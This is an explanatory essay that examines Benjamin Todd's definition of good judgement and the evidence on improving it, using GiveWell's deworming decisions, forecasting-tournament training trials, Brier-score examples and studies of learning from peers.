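# Benjamin Todd's notes on good judgement and how to develop it

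## What does Todd mean by good judgement?

Benjamin Todd defined good judgement as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions" in *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* (Todd, 9 September 2020). Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. The charity is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. People in the movement often named judgement as a trait they wanted more of, but they rarely defined it. A 2020 survey of the movement's leaders used Todd's wording. Roughly half of the article explains what judgement is and why it matters, and the rest gives advice on improving it.

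80,000 Hours keeps updating the page. In March 2026 it still recommended PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts and checking them later. By August it had replaced PredictionBook with Fatebook, a similar tool, but had not changed the definition of good judgement.

People are calibrated when their stated confidence matches their results. For example, about four in five of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out true. If only three in five did, they would be overconfident, and if nearly all did, they would be underconfident. A single claim can't show whether someone is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong about one in five of their 80% claims. Todd wants people to state their confidence in numbers because ordinary language is too vague. He thinks people could easily use "likely" to mean either a 20% chance or an 80% one.

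But calibration is only part of accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Todd's definition doesn't mention resolution, but presumably "weigh complex information" covers it, since a forecaster needs information about the particular day to say 5% on one morning and 90% on another.

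### Four abilities and a decision about worms

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours breaks good judgement into four abilities: focusing on the right questions, weighing many pieces of weak evidence using good rules of thumb, resisting common biases, and reaching well-calibrated conclusions. One of his examples of a decision that needs judgement is whether to focus on deworming, which means giving cheap drugs to every child in an area where intestinal worms are common, without testing each child. GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and recommends grants, has faced this decision many times and publishes its reasoning, so we can see what each ability involves in practice.

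A funder needs to know what more money for deworming would change, which isn't quite the same as whether deworming works. In May 2025 GiveWell (2025) recommended $1.4 million for Deworm the World, to continue its work in four Nigerian states and to wind down GiveWell's support in Kenya and one province of Pakistan. In Kenya the rate of infection with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% in 2021–22, so the decision there depended on how much another year of treatment would add and whether the worms would return once the money stopped. GiveWell's standard cost model was a poor guide to this because it assumes that without GiveWell's funding children would face the same risk of infection as before treatment began. GiveWell expects the true risk to be much lower after years of treatment.

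Then there is the evidence, which points in different directions. Cochrane's *Deworming school children in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of 51 trials, found that regular mass treatment probably has little or no effect on height, haemoglobin or cognition. In trials since 2000 the average weight gain was 0.02 kg, which is indistinguishable from nothing. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis and public policy*, pooled an overlapping set of trials and found a gain of 0.15 kg in places where more than 20% of people had worms. They included five studies that the Cochrane analysis lacked and took different estimates from another eight, which gave them more statistical power to detect a small effect. (Two of the team, Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel, had also run one of the best-known deworming trials.)

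A funder with good judgement doesn't just pick the review they prefer. The dispute matters less for Kenya, where infection is now far below 20%, than for Nigeria. Neither average captures the benefit GiveWell has stressed most. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell sees "a small chance" that treated children will earn much more as adults.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), which reassesses about $10 million of earlier grants for deworming in India, is an example of resisting bias. According to government data, the share of children receiving the drugs rose from about 55% to about 80% within three years of the charity's arrival. Taken at face value, that made the grants about 25 times as good as GiveWell's benchmark. But this calculation attributes the entire rise to the charity, which had deliberately chosen states with low coverage that might have caught up anyway.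 GiveWell allowed for this and for conflicting data, and its best guess was 8 times the benchmark, with a pessimistic figure of 2 and an optimistic figure of 16. It also discounted Indian officials' warm praise for the charity as possible courtesy, because the charity's staff were in the room.

A funder also has a motive to think well of its own past decisions, but GiveWell has accepted correction from outsiders at least once. In Cohen's *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, a GiveWell researcher credits criticism from another research group, the Happier Lives Institute, for a change to the deworming model that allows for income gains fading over time.

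Good judgement should produce a conclusion with a degree of confidence attached. For the 2025 grant, GiveWell put 65% on the Kenyan government running some deworming activities of its own in 2028 if outside support ends, and 55% on the same for 2029. Two forecasts are too few to show whether GiveWell is calibrated, and a long enough record takes time to build. Of the four forecasts GiveWell attached to a 2023 grant for the Indian programme, only one had come due by the time of the lookback. It came true, but GiveWell had given it 95%, and nearly any forecaster would have got it right.

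### Why not use the dictionary's definition?

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd rejects two definitions of judgement as too broad. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition covers both forming "valuable opinions" and making "good decisions". The other, which he credits to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, is considering "the relative costs and benefits of potential actions" and choosing the most suitable. (The same wording appears in *Browse by Transferable Skills* on O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations.) Todd objects that such definitions make judgement a central trait "almost by definition". If judgement just means deciding well, a funder trivially needs it, and nobody could discover that some other trait mattered more.

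Todd distinguishes judgement from several things people often confuse with it. One is strategic thinking, which means finding the top priorities, making a plan and improving it over time. Judgement helps with this, but a good plan can also reduce the need for judgement. For example, GiveWell funded the Kenyan programme through 2027 partly because Deworm the World was considering a new infection survey in 2026. The results could then shape the plan for leaving, so GiveWell would have to rely less on guesswork.

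Expertise is knowledge of the subject. Todd thinks it is useful, all else equal, but he cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many experts' judgements are not especially accurate. A parasitologist who knows how worms spread may have no particular insight into whether a finance ministry will pay for deworming pills.

Todd thinks decision making depends on judgement, strategy and intelligence together. GiveWell's treatment of deworming shows why a conclusion is different from a decision. Devex reports that GiveWell took deworming programmes off its list of top charities because their impact was too uncertain, but continued to estimate that they were highly cost-effective. Another evaluator could accept all of GiveWell's probabilities and still keep deworming on the list because it was more willing to recommend cheap long shots. The two would disagree about what a list of top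 charities is for, and better calibration wouldn't resolve that.

### Intelligence and the figure of 0.7

Todd thinks of intelligence as something like "processing speed": the ability to make connections, have insights and solve well-defined problems. He says it helps with judgement, but very bright people sometimes still make dumb decisions out of overconfidence or bias. He considers "rationality", as studied by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, closely related to good judgement, and says its correlation with intelligence is about 0.7.

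The figure is right. Stanovich and two colleagues built a 20-part test of rational thinking, and Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, reports that total scores correlated at 0.695 with a composite of three verbal tests like those in IQ batteries. Squaring that correlation shows that the two measures share about 48% of their variation. (Ritchie also writes "over two thirds", which must be a slip.) Ritchie thought this embarrassing for Stanovich, who had presented rationality as something that intelligence tests miss. Ritchie also expected a fuller IQ test to show an even closer link.

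A correlation of 0.7 between intelligence and rationality leaves some room for clever people with poor judgement, but Todd's bright people who "often" make dumb decisions would be quite rare. If both traits follow the usual bell curve, people two standard deviations above average in intelligence (roughly the cut-off for the top 2%) will on average be 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in rationality, and only about one in forty will be below that mean.

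Intelligence seems to be less closely related to calibration, which is the part that Todd put into his definition, than to the test as a whole. In an interview with Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich said that the part of the test measuring overconfidence correlated with intelligence at only 0.38. So did the part on myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours one's own opinion. With a correlation of 0.38, about one in five of the same very intelligent people would be worse calibrated than average. The lower correlation is probably partly an artefact, because short subtests are noisier than a long test and noise lowers correlations. Even so, 0.7 looks too high for the correlation between intelligence and calibration.

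Later studies disagree about rationality as a whole. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people and used a statistical method that removes measurement error. If Ritchie was right, this should have raised the correlation between rationality and intelligence, yet they found 0.54. However, they used only four reasoning tasks, while Stanovich used 20 subtests. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh concluded from data on 1,570 twins that rationality is hardly separate from intelligence at all.

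Bates measured rationality with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a handful of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Each puzzle has one right answer and supplies everything needed to find it, so it isn't surprising that people with higher IQ scores tend to do better. The deworming decision differs in both respects. Neither study measured calibration, so neither is strong evidence on whether Todd's kind of judgement is separate from intelligence.

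### Three wider accounts

*Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*, a forum post from March 2022, lists Todd's definition alongside others that people in effective altruism wrote at about the same time. The others are all broader than his.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI-safety researcher, wrote in 2019 about people who want to do good in unusual careers, where few others can tell them what to work on. The first item on his list of what good judgement involves is spotting the important questions, which means quickly seeing the key considerations in a new topic and what one needs to find out. He also included making quick and mostly sound guesses, sensing which plans are likely to work, and knowing when one is out of one's depth, whom to ask and whom to trust. Todd also lists spotting the important questions, but he mentions trust only in passing, when he says that people who leave hard decisions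 to others still need enough judgement to choose whom to listen to. Shlegeris says he is good at some of these things but not great overall, so he evidently doesn't think of judgement as one ability that a person has or lacks.

Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote *"Good judgement" and its components* in August 2020, after Todd asked him about the subject. He defines good judgement as whatever mental processes tend to lead to good decisions. It consists of understanding, which includes calibrated estimates, and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that people learn from experience or from one another. He adds the skill of deciding how much weight each perspective deserves.

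His example is an advert that would bring in customers but contains a minor inaccuracy, and fixing it would make the wording much clumsier. The person deciding has the rule "don't lie", the rule that adverts should be snappy, a gut feeling about what will happen, a spreadsheet, a partner's advice and a professional marketer's advice. All six are useful, but no formula combines them. Cotton-Barratt thinks people nearly always rely on heuristics to weigh them too, because at some point they have to stop analysing and choose.

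Todd's definition handles only part of this case. A well-calibrated advertiser would know roughly how many customers the advert would win and how likely anyone was to notice the error, but might still publish it when they shouldn't. Someone who cares only about consequences could treat "don't lie" as shorthand for a prediction about what happens to people who become known for lying. But for anyone who thinks lying is wrong in itself, the rule isn't a prediction, so they can't get it from better calibration.

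Linch, a forum writer, gives the cleanest division of good judgement into parts. In August 2020 he asked how it differs from forecasting skill, and answered his own question by saying that good judgement means forming good enough models of the world with limited time and information, then making good decisions based on them. A commenter on the 2022 collection liked this because it resembles an older distinction between epistemic rationality (having true beliefs) and instrumental rationality (acting to get what one wants). Linch also notes that forecasting skill isn't enough even for the modelling part, since a person can be very accurate about something useless, or right only where everyone else is too.

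Todd's definition covers what Linch calls models, but not decisions. It is even narrower than Todd's own list, since a person could meet it by weighing complex information and reaching calibrated conclusions about questions that don't matter. It also leaves out the values that determine what to do with a conclusion and the courage to act on it.

In return, his definition describes a trait that a person can be shown to lack. If a funder makes a hundred forecasts at 80% and sixty come true, the funder is overconfident, however impressive the reasoning sounded. It is hard to think of a comparable test for asking the right questions or for weighing a marketer's advice against a partner's. Todd acknowledges that forecasting research doesn't cover how to choose the questions, but most of his advice is still about forecasting because he finds the best evidence there.

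## Do calibration training and forecasting practice improve judgement?

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd calls improving judgement "an unsolved problem". He trusts Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting more than other work on the subject for two reasons. Tetlock scored people's predictions about current affairs, so he could tell who was good at making them. He and his colleagues also tested a short training course in a randomised trial, which few people have done for other ways of improving decisions.

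### An hour of calibration training

Todd's first suggestion is to spend an hour or two on calibration training. The trainee reads a statement such as "Rome is further north than New York" (which is true), decides whether it is true, and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. After a few dozen statements, they check their answers and count how many they got right at each level of confidence. If they were right about only 65% of the statements they felt 80% sure of, they say 65% when they have that feeling in the next round, and check again. This teaches them how reliable their feelings of confidence are, without adding to their knowledge of geography.

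The example of 80% and 65% comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016), which Todd considers the best overview of the research. Muehlhauser wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He described his thoughts as preliminary and said he had only skimmed many of the studies.

The published evidence Muehlhauser cites includes a 2004 review of experiments in which feedback improved people's calibration, in some cases for a long time. He also cites the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which gave its geologists old files with the drilling results removed and asked them to estimate the probability of oil. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated.

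Doug Hubbard, whose firm sells calibration training, reports the most impressive numbers. He says the firm has trained over 1,000 people since 2001 and that 80% of them reached perfect calibration within a few hours. However, that was on trivia questions, and a short quiz is easy to pass by luck. Someone who answers ten questions at 90% confidence but is really right only 80% of the time still has a better than one in three chance of getting at least nine right. Hubbard also says the training predicts success at real forecasts, based on his own data and at least one controlled trial that wasn't randomised.

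Other studies are less encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes two older experiments, one of which involved 22 hour-long sessions. Training helped somewhat in both, but the benefit faded and didn't extend far beyond the kind of question used in training. Martin and Mandel (2025) compared two kinds of feedback in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*. One group saw a score after every answer and learned after each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident, which is close to the routine above. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. Calibration quizzes are still worth trying because they take only an hour, but Hubbard's 80% isn't a good guide to how much they will help.

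### Three forecasters

Even if calibration training works, it can fix only one kind of error. We can use the Brier score to see how much that error matters. The score is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gives and what happens, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. A says 50% every time. B says 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. C groups the events as B does but says 95% and 5%.

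| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The score is 0.25, which depends only on how often the events happen, plus the calibration error minus the resolution. C's calibration error is 0.15², the squared gap between C's 95% forecasts and the 80% that came true. B and C both have a resolution of 0.3², because 80% of the events they called likely happened, compared with 50% of all the events.

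A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated if the event happens on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't show on which days it is more likely. Calibration training can't fix this, because the forecaster would need to know something about the events. It can help someone who already knows which events are more likely but gives probabilities that are too high or too low.

This helps assess an objection to Todd's definition. A commenter on *Judgement as a key need in EA*, the forum post in which Todd announced his article, said that calibration seemed roughly "orthogonal" to having the right answer more often, and so wasn't a large share of what they cared about. They are right that the two are distinct, since B and C lean the right way on the same eight events out of ten. But calibration still matters to people who act on their beliefs, because they need to know how far to trust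 them. C would stake $9 to win $1 on an event they consider 95% likely, and would lose $1 per bet on average, while B would decline. The commenter is also partly right that calibration is a small share of what matters, at least in this example, because B's resolution improves B's score four times as much as C's overconfidence worsens C's.

Lower confidence isn't always better, either. If training made B less confident, and B started forecasting 65% and 35%, B's score would be 0.1825, just as bad as C's.

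### The Good Judgment Project's trials

Tetlock's trial took place in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the training results over all four years.

The team recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. In the last two years, the volunteers were 83% male and 41 years old on average, and two thirds had done some graduate study. Each year they chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until a question closed. The team paid them up to $250 for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

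The researchers randomly assigned people to an online course of at most an hour or to a control group with no training. By the third year the course was called CHAMPS KNOW, after its ten principles. CHAMPS stands for comparison classes (how often similar events happen), hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts as news arrives, mathematical models, post-mortems, and selecting which questions deserve effort. KNOW, which covers politics, stands for knowing the powerful players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards.

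The project's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, rather than 0 to 1, because the team added up the squared errors for every possible answer. In an example from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), a 90% forecast that comes true scores 0.1² for "yes" and 0.1² for "no", or 0.02 in total. For yes-or-no questions, halving the project's scores makes them comparable with those of A, B and C.

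| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(The first year has two figures because the team tried two courses, one on probability and one on imagining scenarios. Chang and colleagues summarise the gains as 6 to 11%, although their own figure for the second year is 12%.)

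These are good results for an hour's work. C's score would improve by 12% if C forecast like B, so the gains are about what we would expect from correcting moderate overconfidence. That does seem to explain most of the improvement. Moore and colleagues analysed nearly half a million forecasts from the first three years. Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, but the share of questions on which their favoured answer was correct only rose from 60.7% to 61.5%. Mellers and colleagues did find that training improved resolution as well as calibration, so the gains didn't come only from reduced overconfidence.

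Some of the benefit could come from trainees taking the task more seriously, since the control group got nothing in place of the training. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which could bias the comparison if training affected who carried on. But Mellers and colleagues also found that training helped in a much larger group, which included people in teams, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

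Todd says that the effect lasted "for several years", which is too strong. The four years of gains show only that an hour of training helps for a tournament season, or about nine months, because the team revised the course each year and kept returning volunteers in the same group. Most experiments of this kind still follow people for much less time than that.

It is also hard to know which parts of the course mattered. In the fourth year, trainees ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes made more accurate forecasts, and those who ticked post-mortems made less accurate ones. Neither result is strong evidence of cause, because people hold post-mortems after getting things wrong, and a question with an obvious comparison class may be easier to forecast.

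### Does practice help, or just cleverness?

Todd says that practice is the best way to improve at forecasting, as with any skill. The tournament evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for training. Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question, which they call "targeted practice", were more accurate. But people who return to a question have also read more recent news about it, which would improve their scores even if their skill stayed the same. Comparing veterans of earlier years with newcomers is a better test of practice, and the veterans didn't do significantly better. Moore and colleagues likewise found that forecasters with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one.

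People may learn most of what they can from scores within a few months, which would fit Moore and colleagues' finding that calibration improved during each year. Either way, the evidence doesn't suggest that someone with three years of forecasting experience has better judgement than someone with one.

Chang and colleagues also measured cognitive ability with tests of numeracy, abstract reasoning and resisting tempting wrong answers, and the combined score predicted accuracy in every year. Measures of grit and open-mindedness mostly didn't predict it. After the first year, there was no sign that training helped clever people more or less than others. All these factors together explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

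In 2020 Todd wrote, without citing a source, that judgement "seems more possible to improve" than intelligence. In *All the evidence-based advice we found on how to be more successful* (2025), he goes further and says that the research that separates rationality from intelligence has shown that rationality is easier to train. Correlations between the two can't show this, because they come from testing people without trying to train them. A real test would try to train both and compare the gains. The Good Judgment Project's trial supports the smaller claim that an hour's course can improve forecasting, but it didn't include any attempt to raise intelligence.

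The largest differences in accuracy in the tournament came from teamwork and selection. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, see other people's forecasts, or discuss questions online in teams of up to 25. Teams did best and people working alone did worst. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. In the second year, the superforecasters' scores averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question, slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained people working alone averaged in the last week.

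We can't tell how much of this came from grouping top forecasters together, because no comparison group of them stayed in ordinary teams. The grouped forecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. But their results didn't slip back towards the average after the first year, as we'd expect if those first-year results had been luck.

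### Tetlock's advice on one forecast

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours reproduces Tetlock's ten "commandments" for forecasters, plus an eleventh, which is not to treat them as commandments. Some are hard to act on. The advice to strike the right balance between under- and overconfidence, for example, gives a goal but no way to reach it. But five are things a person can practise, and Mellers and colleagues describe a question from the tournament that shows how. On 1 September 2011, forecasters had to predict whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year.

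The first step is triage, which means skipping questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can answer. This question is in between, because there is a history of such clashes to learn from.

The next step is to take the outside view, which means starting from how often similar events happen. Clashes like this occurred in about one in five four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20%.

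The forecaster then breaks the problem into parts by asking how often coastguards board foreign fishing boats, how often the crews resist, and how often someone dies. Someone who knew that patrols had doubled that autumn would have a reason to go above 20%.

The forecaster then updates the estimate, usually in small steps. If there has been no clash by the start of November, half the time has gone and the probability should be about 11%. By 10 December, with three weeks left, it should be about 4%. These figures assume that a clash is equally likely on any day. The best forecasters did lower their estimates gradually.

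On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death.

The last step is to score the forecast and look for mistakes, without pretending that the outcome was obvious all along. Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who said 15% throughout would have scored the same. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to saying about 19%. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this outcome doesn't show that the training made people worse or that 20% was too low. A forecaster needs to look at a few dozen of their 20% forecasts together to learn whether they are too low, which is why Tetlock insists on keeping score.

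### From forecasting to judgement

Most people who read Todd's advice want to choose causes, jobs and grants rather than predict events such as clashes at sea. Todd thinks forecasting and judgement overlap enough that improving at one will probably improve the other.

In the comments on *Judgement as a key need in EA*, a reader called Misha doubted that general calibration training would improve judgement overall, and thought forecasting practice seemed only somewhat more promising. He had looked at research on transfer, the carrying over of a skill from one kind of task to another. He expected more from skills that are directly useful in many decisions, like using spreadsheets and writing clearly. Todd replied that his best guess was that there is some transfer, though there was less evidence than he would like. He added that he wasn't really relying on transfer, because forecasting is part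 of judgement and people get better at skills they practise.

I don't think that reply works as stated, one might say on Misha's behalf, because "forecasting" isn't a single task.

Someone who has practised on trivia or elections three months away still has to transfer the skill to questions like whether a new research field will matter in twenty years.

There is some evidence that training transfers between similar kinds of forecasting. The Good Judgment Project gave everyone the same general course, then asked them to forecast events on topics ranging from Syria to the euro. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) describes an exploratory study of 153 business students who forecast American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training, unrelated to football, modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores.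 But in both football and geopolitics, forecasters can get clear questions and quick answers, which isn't true of choosing a career.

Another commenter thought forecasting was a much smaller part of judgement than Todd suggests, and would have been surprised if most of the leaders in the 2020 survey considered the two "very closely related". Todd disagreed, and pointed out that Muehlhauser also treats them as related in his review. This is a weak argument, since Muehlhauser set out to review ways of making accurate forecasts.

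A third commenter gave Todd a better defence, arguing that apart from basic values, good judgement is all prediction. Choosing well means predicting what each option would lead to, and even picking the right question means predicting which answer will be useful. This is plausible for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. But the commenter conceded that these predictions can never be as well calibrated as Tetlock's, because they concern the difference between the chosen option and the best alternative, and nobody observes the alternative. If GiveWell stops funding deworming in Kenya, it can find out what happens to infection rates, but not what would have happened with another year of funding. Someone also has to think of the options before a forecaster can compare them. So even if judgement is all prediction, much of it can't be given the scores that made Tetlock's research convincing.

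Distance in time causes a similar problem. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and without a simple baseline for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast was impressive or easy.

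Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the main results in 2005. Accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. Long-range forecasting may be possible, but we don't know whether training helps with it.

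Open Philanthropy records its own predictions about grants, such as whether a charity will hire certain staff in time. This record is the closest thing to a test on the decisions Todd's readers face, and many of the organisation's staff had done several hours of calibration training. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports on 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false. The predictions were well calibrated overall, except those made with over 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of those came true, but there were just eight of them.

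Their Brier score was 0.217 on the 0-to-1 scale, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The shortfall was nearly all in resolution, which was 0.037, compared with 0.09 for B in the example above. With perfect calibration they would still have scored about 0.213, so they were more like A than C, and more calibration training would hardly have helped.

Some of these figures may be too favourable, because the people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and many overdue predictions had no score yet. There was also no untrained group for comparison. Still, the pattern makes sense. Prieto relays Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become calibrated through reflection and training, but resolution requires gathering information about the case at hand. Staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that spending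 longer would be worth it.

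## What can be learned from other people, and when should one defer to them?

Other people can give a forecaster information that calibration training can't, and they may also pass on better habits of thinking. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd says he expects the best way to improve is to spend time with people who have good judgement, though he hasn't seen research on this. Learners can copy them, practise with them in an easy and enjoyable way, and get immediate feedback. Many people he knows say that debating difficult questions with people who have good judgement helped them more than anything else.

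Owen Cotton-Barratt adds that rules of thumb are hard to learn from writing. One of his examples is to put a lot of weight on coding tests when hiring programmers. The rule is easy to write down, but a new manager also needs to know how much weight to give the tests and when to ignore them. He recommends asking good judges about decisions that seem surprising, and getting feedback on one's own decisions from someone who knows the circumstances. But he warns that people can pass rules on without checking them against experience, so a rule can spread after it stops being useful. If applicants learn to rehearse for coding tests, managers who only copied the rule may be slow to notice that the tests no longer identify good programmers.

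### Star analysts and their colleagues

Nobody seems to have tested Todd's advice directly, by randomly assigning people to work alongside someone with proven good judgement and later scoring the judgements they make alone. The closest evidence comes from financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and can compare their forecasts with the results.

Do and Zhang (2020), in *Peer Effects among Financial Analysts*, studied what happened between 1994 and 2017 when a brokerage house hired a "star", meaning an analyst on *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list. After a star arrived, the existing analysts' forecasts became 5.6% more accurate, relative to those of analysts at firms where no star came or went. Their accuracy changed little when a star left. This fits with the analysts having learned from the star, because those who had only been borrowing the star's opinions should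 have got worse after the departure. Do and Zhang also found no link between analysts' accuracy and the arrival of a star in the following year, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that stars join firms that are already improving.

However, IESE Insight's *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company* describes a study by Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro that reached the opposite conclusion, that existing analysts did worse after a star arrived, apparently because the star took resources away from them. The study measured the profits from analysts' stock recommendations rather than the accuracy of their earnings forecasts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Earnings forecasts are closer to what Todd means by judgement. But Prato and Ferraro point out that the magazine bases its list on a survey of investors, so stars' reputations may exceed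 their skill. Anyone who follows Todd's advice could likewise mistake reputation for good judgement when choosing whom to spend time with.

The new colleague may not need to be a star. *Peer-level analyst transitions* compares analysts in the same firm at the same time, and finds that those who covered the same industry as a new arrival went on to make more accurate forecasts than those who didn't. A general improvement at the firm wouldn't explain this difference. The finding suggests that people learn most from good judges who work on the same subject.

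In two laboratory experiments on estimating quantities, Stern and colleagues (2017) found that working with a group just once made people's own later estimates more accurate. *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance* reports that after a group discussion, members made judgements in more similar ways, and continued to do so when they later judged related questions alone.

People can also pick up bad habits from each other. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (2021), Cheng, Anderson and colleagues randomly paired people to work together and found that partners converged on similar levels of overconfidence. The Psychologist reports that such effects could last several days, and that people were largely unaware of them. So Todd is probably right that people absorb habits "almost automatically", but this is also a reason to choose one's company carefully.

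The Good Judgment Project's teams come closest to the debates Todd describes, since members shared news, argued about the evidence and criticised one another's reasoning. But the researchers scored people while they were in teams, so their better results don't show whether they would have forecast better alone afterwards.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Todd also recommends the outlook that Tetlock found among good forecasters. They look at a problem from many perspectives, treat their beliefs as hypotheses to test, and change their minds when the facts change. Tetlock calls such people foxes, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog might judge every deworming programme only by the theory that foreign aid lets governments neglect their duties. A fox would also consider the infection rate, the health ministry's budget and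 what happened when other donors left.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarises Tetlock's study of 284 political experts, in which the foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs. The evidence from the later tournament is weaker. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 people who forecast in both of that tournament's first two years. Their scores on an open-mindedness questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 1% of the differences in accuracy between people. A single question about whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog did about equally badly, with a correlation of 0.09. The question may be partly at fault, since people may not know that they are hedgehogs.

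Changing one's mind had a much stronger link to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between accuracy and the number of forecasts people made per question. The link disappeared when Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, so the advantage seems to have come from later news, which is still a good reason to update.

This evidence doesn't show that the fox's outlook causes accuracy. The researchers measured people's outlooks but didn't try to change them, and something else, such as an interest in politics, could make people both open-minded and accurate. The best causal evidence is indirect. The project's training course improved accuracy in a randomised trial. It told people to average several estimates and to beware of looking only for evidence that confirms what they think. Those are fox-like habits, but the course also taught many other things, so these habits may not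 have caused the improvement.

### Knowing the subject

Todd's advice to learn about the subject has somewhat better support. In Mellers and colleagues' study, scores on two tests of political knowledge had a combined correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, the same as for intelligence. One tournament question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who knew only that most members were in favour might have expected a quick vote, while someone who understood the UN would have known the many ways to delay one. Such knowledge improves resolution rather than calibration. But the correlation may exaggerate the benefit of studying, because people who enjoy forecasting may also read more about politics.

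Knowing a subject well isn't enough to forecast it well. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock describes a project to forecast events in the computer game *Civilization V*. Some people who knew the game well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. Knowledge can also make hedgehogs too sure of themselves. In Tetlock's study of experts, those who most disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to be overconfident in their long-range forecasts in their own field.

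### What averaging guarantees

Another way to use other people's knowledge is to average their forecasts. Suppose D, E and F give an event probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%. As before, the error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens.

| | Forecast | Error if it happens | Error if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| E | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| F | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
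| Average of the three errors | | 0.247 | 0.447 |
| Error of the mean forecast | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The mean forecast's squared error is 0.087 lower than the average squared error of the three forecasts, whether or not the event happens. That gap is the variance of the forecasts, or their average squared distance from their mean of 60%. Variance can't be negative, so the mean forecast is always at least as good as the individual forecasts are on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree.

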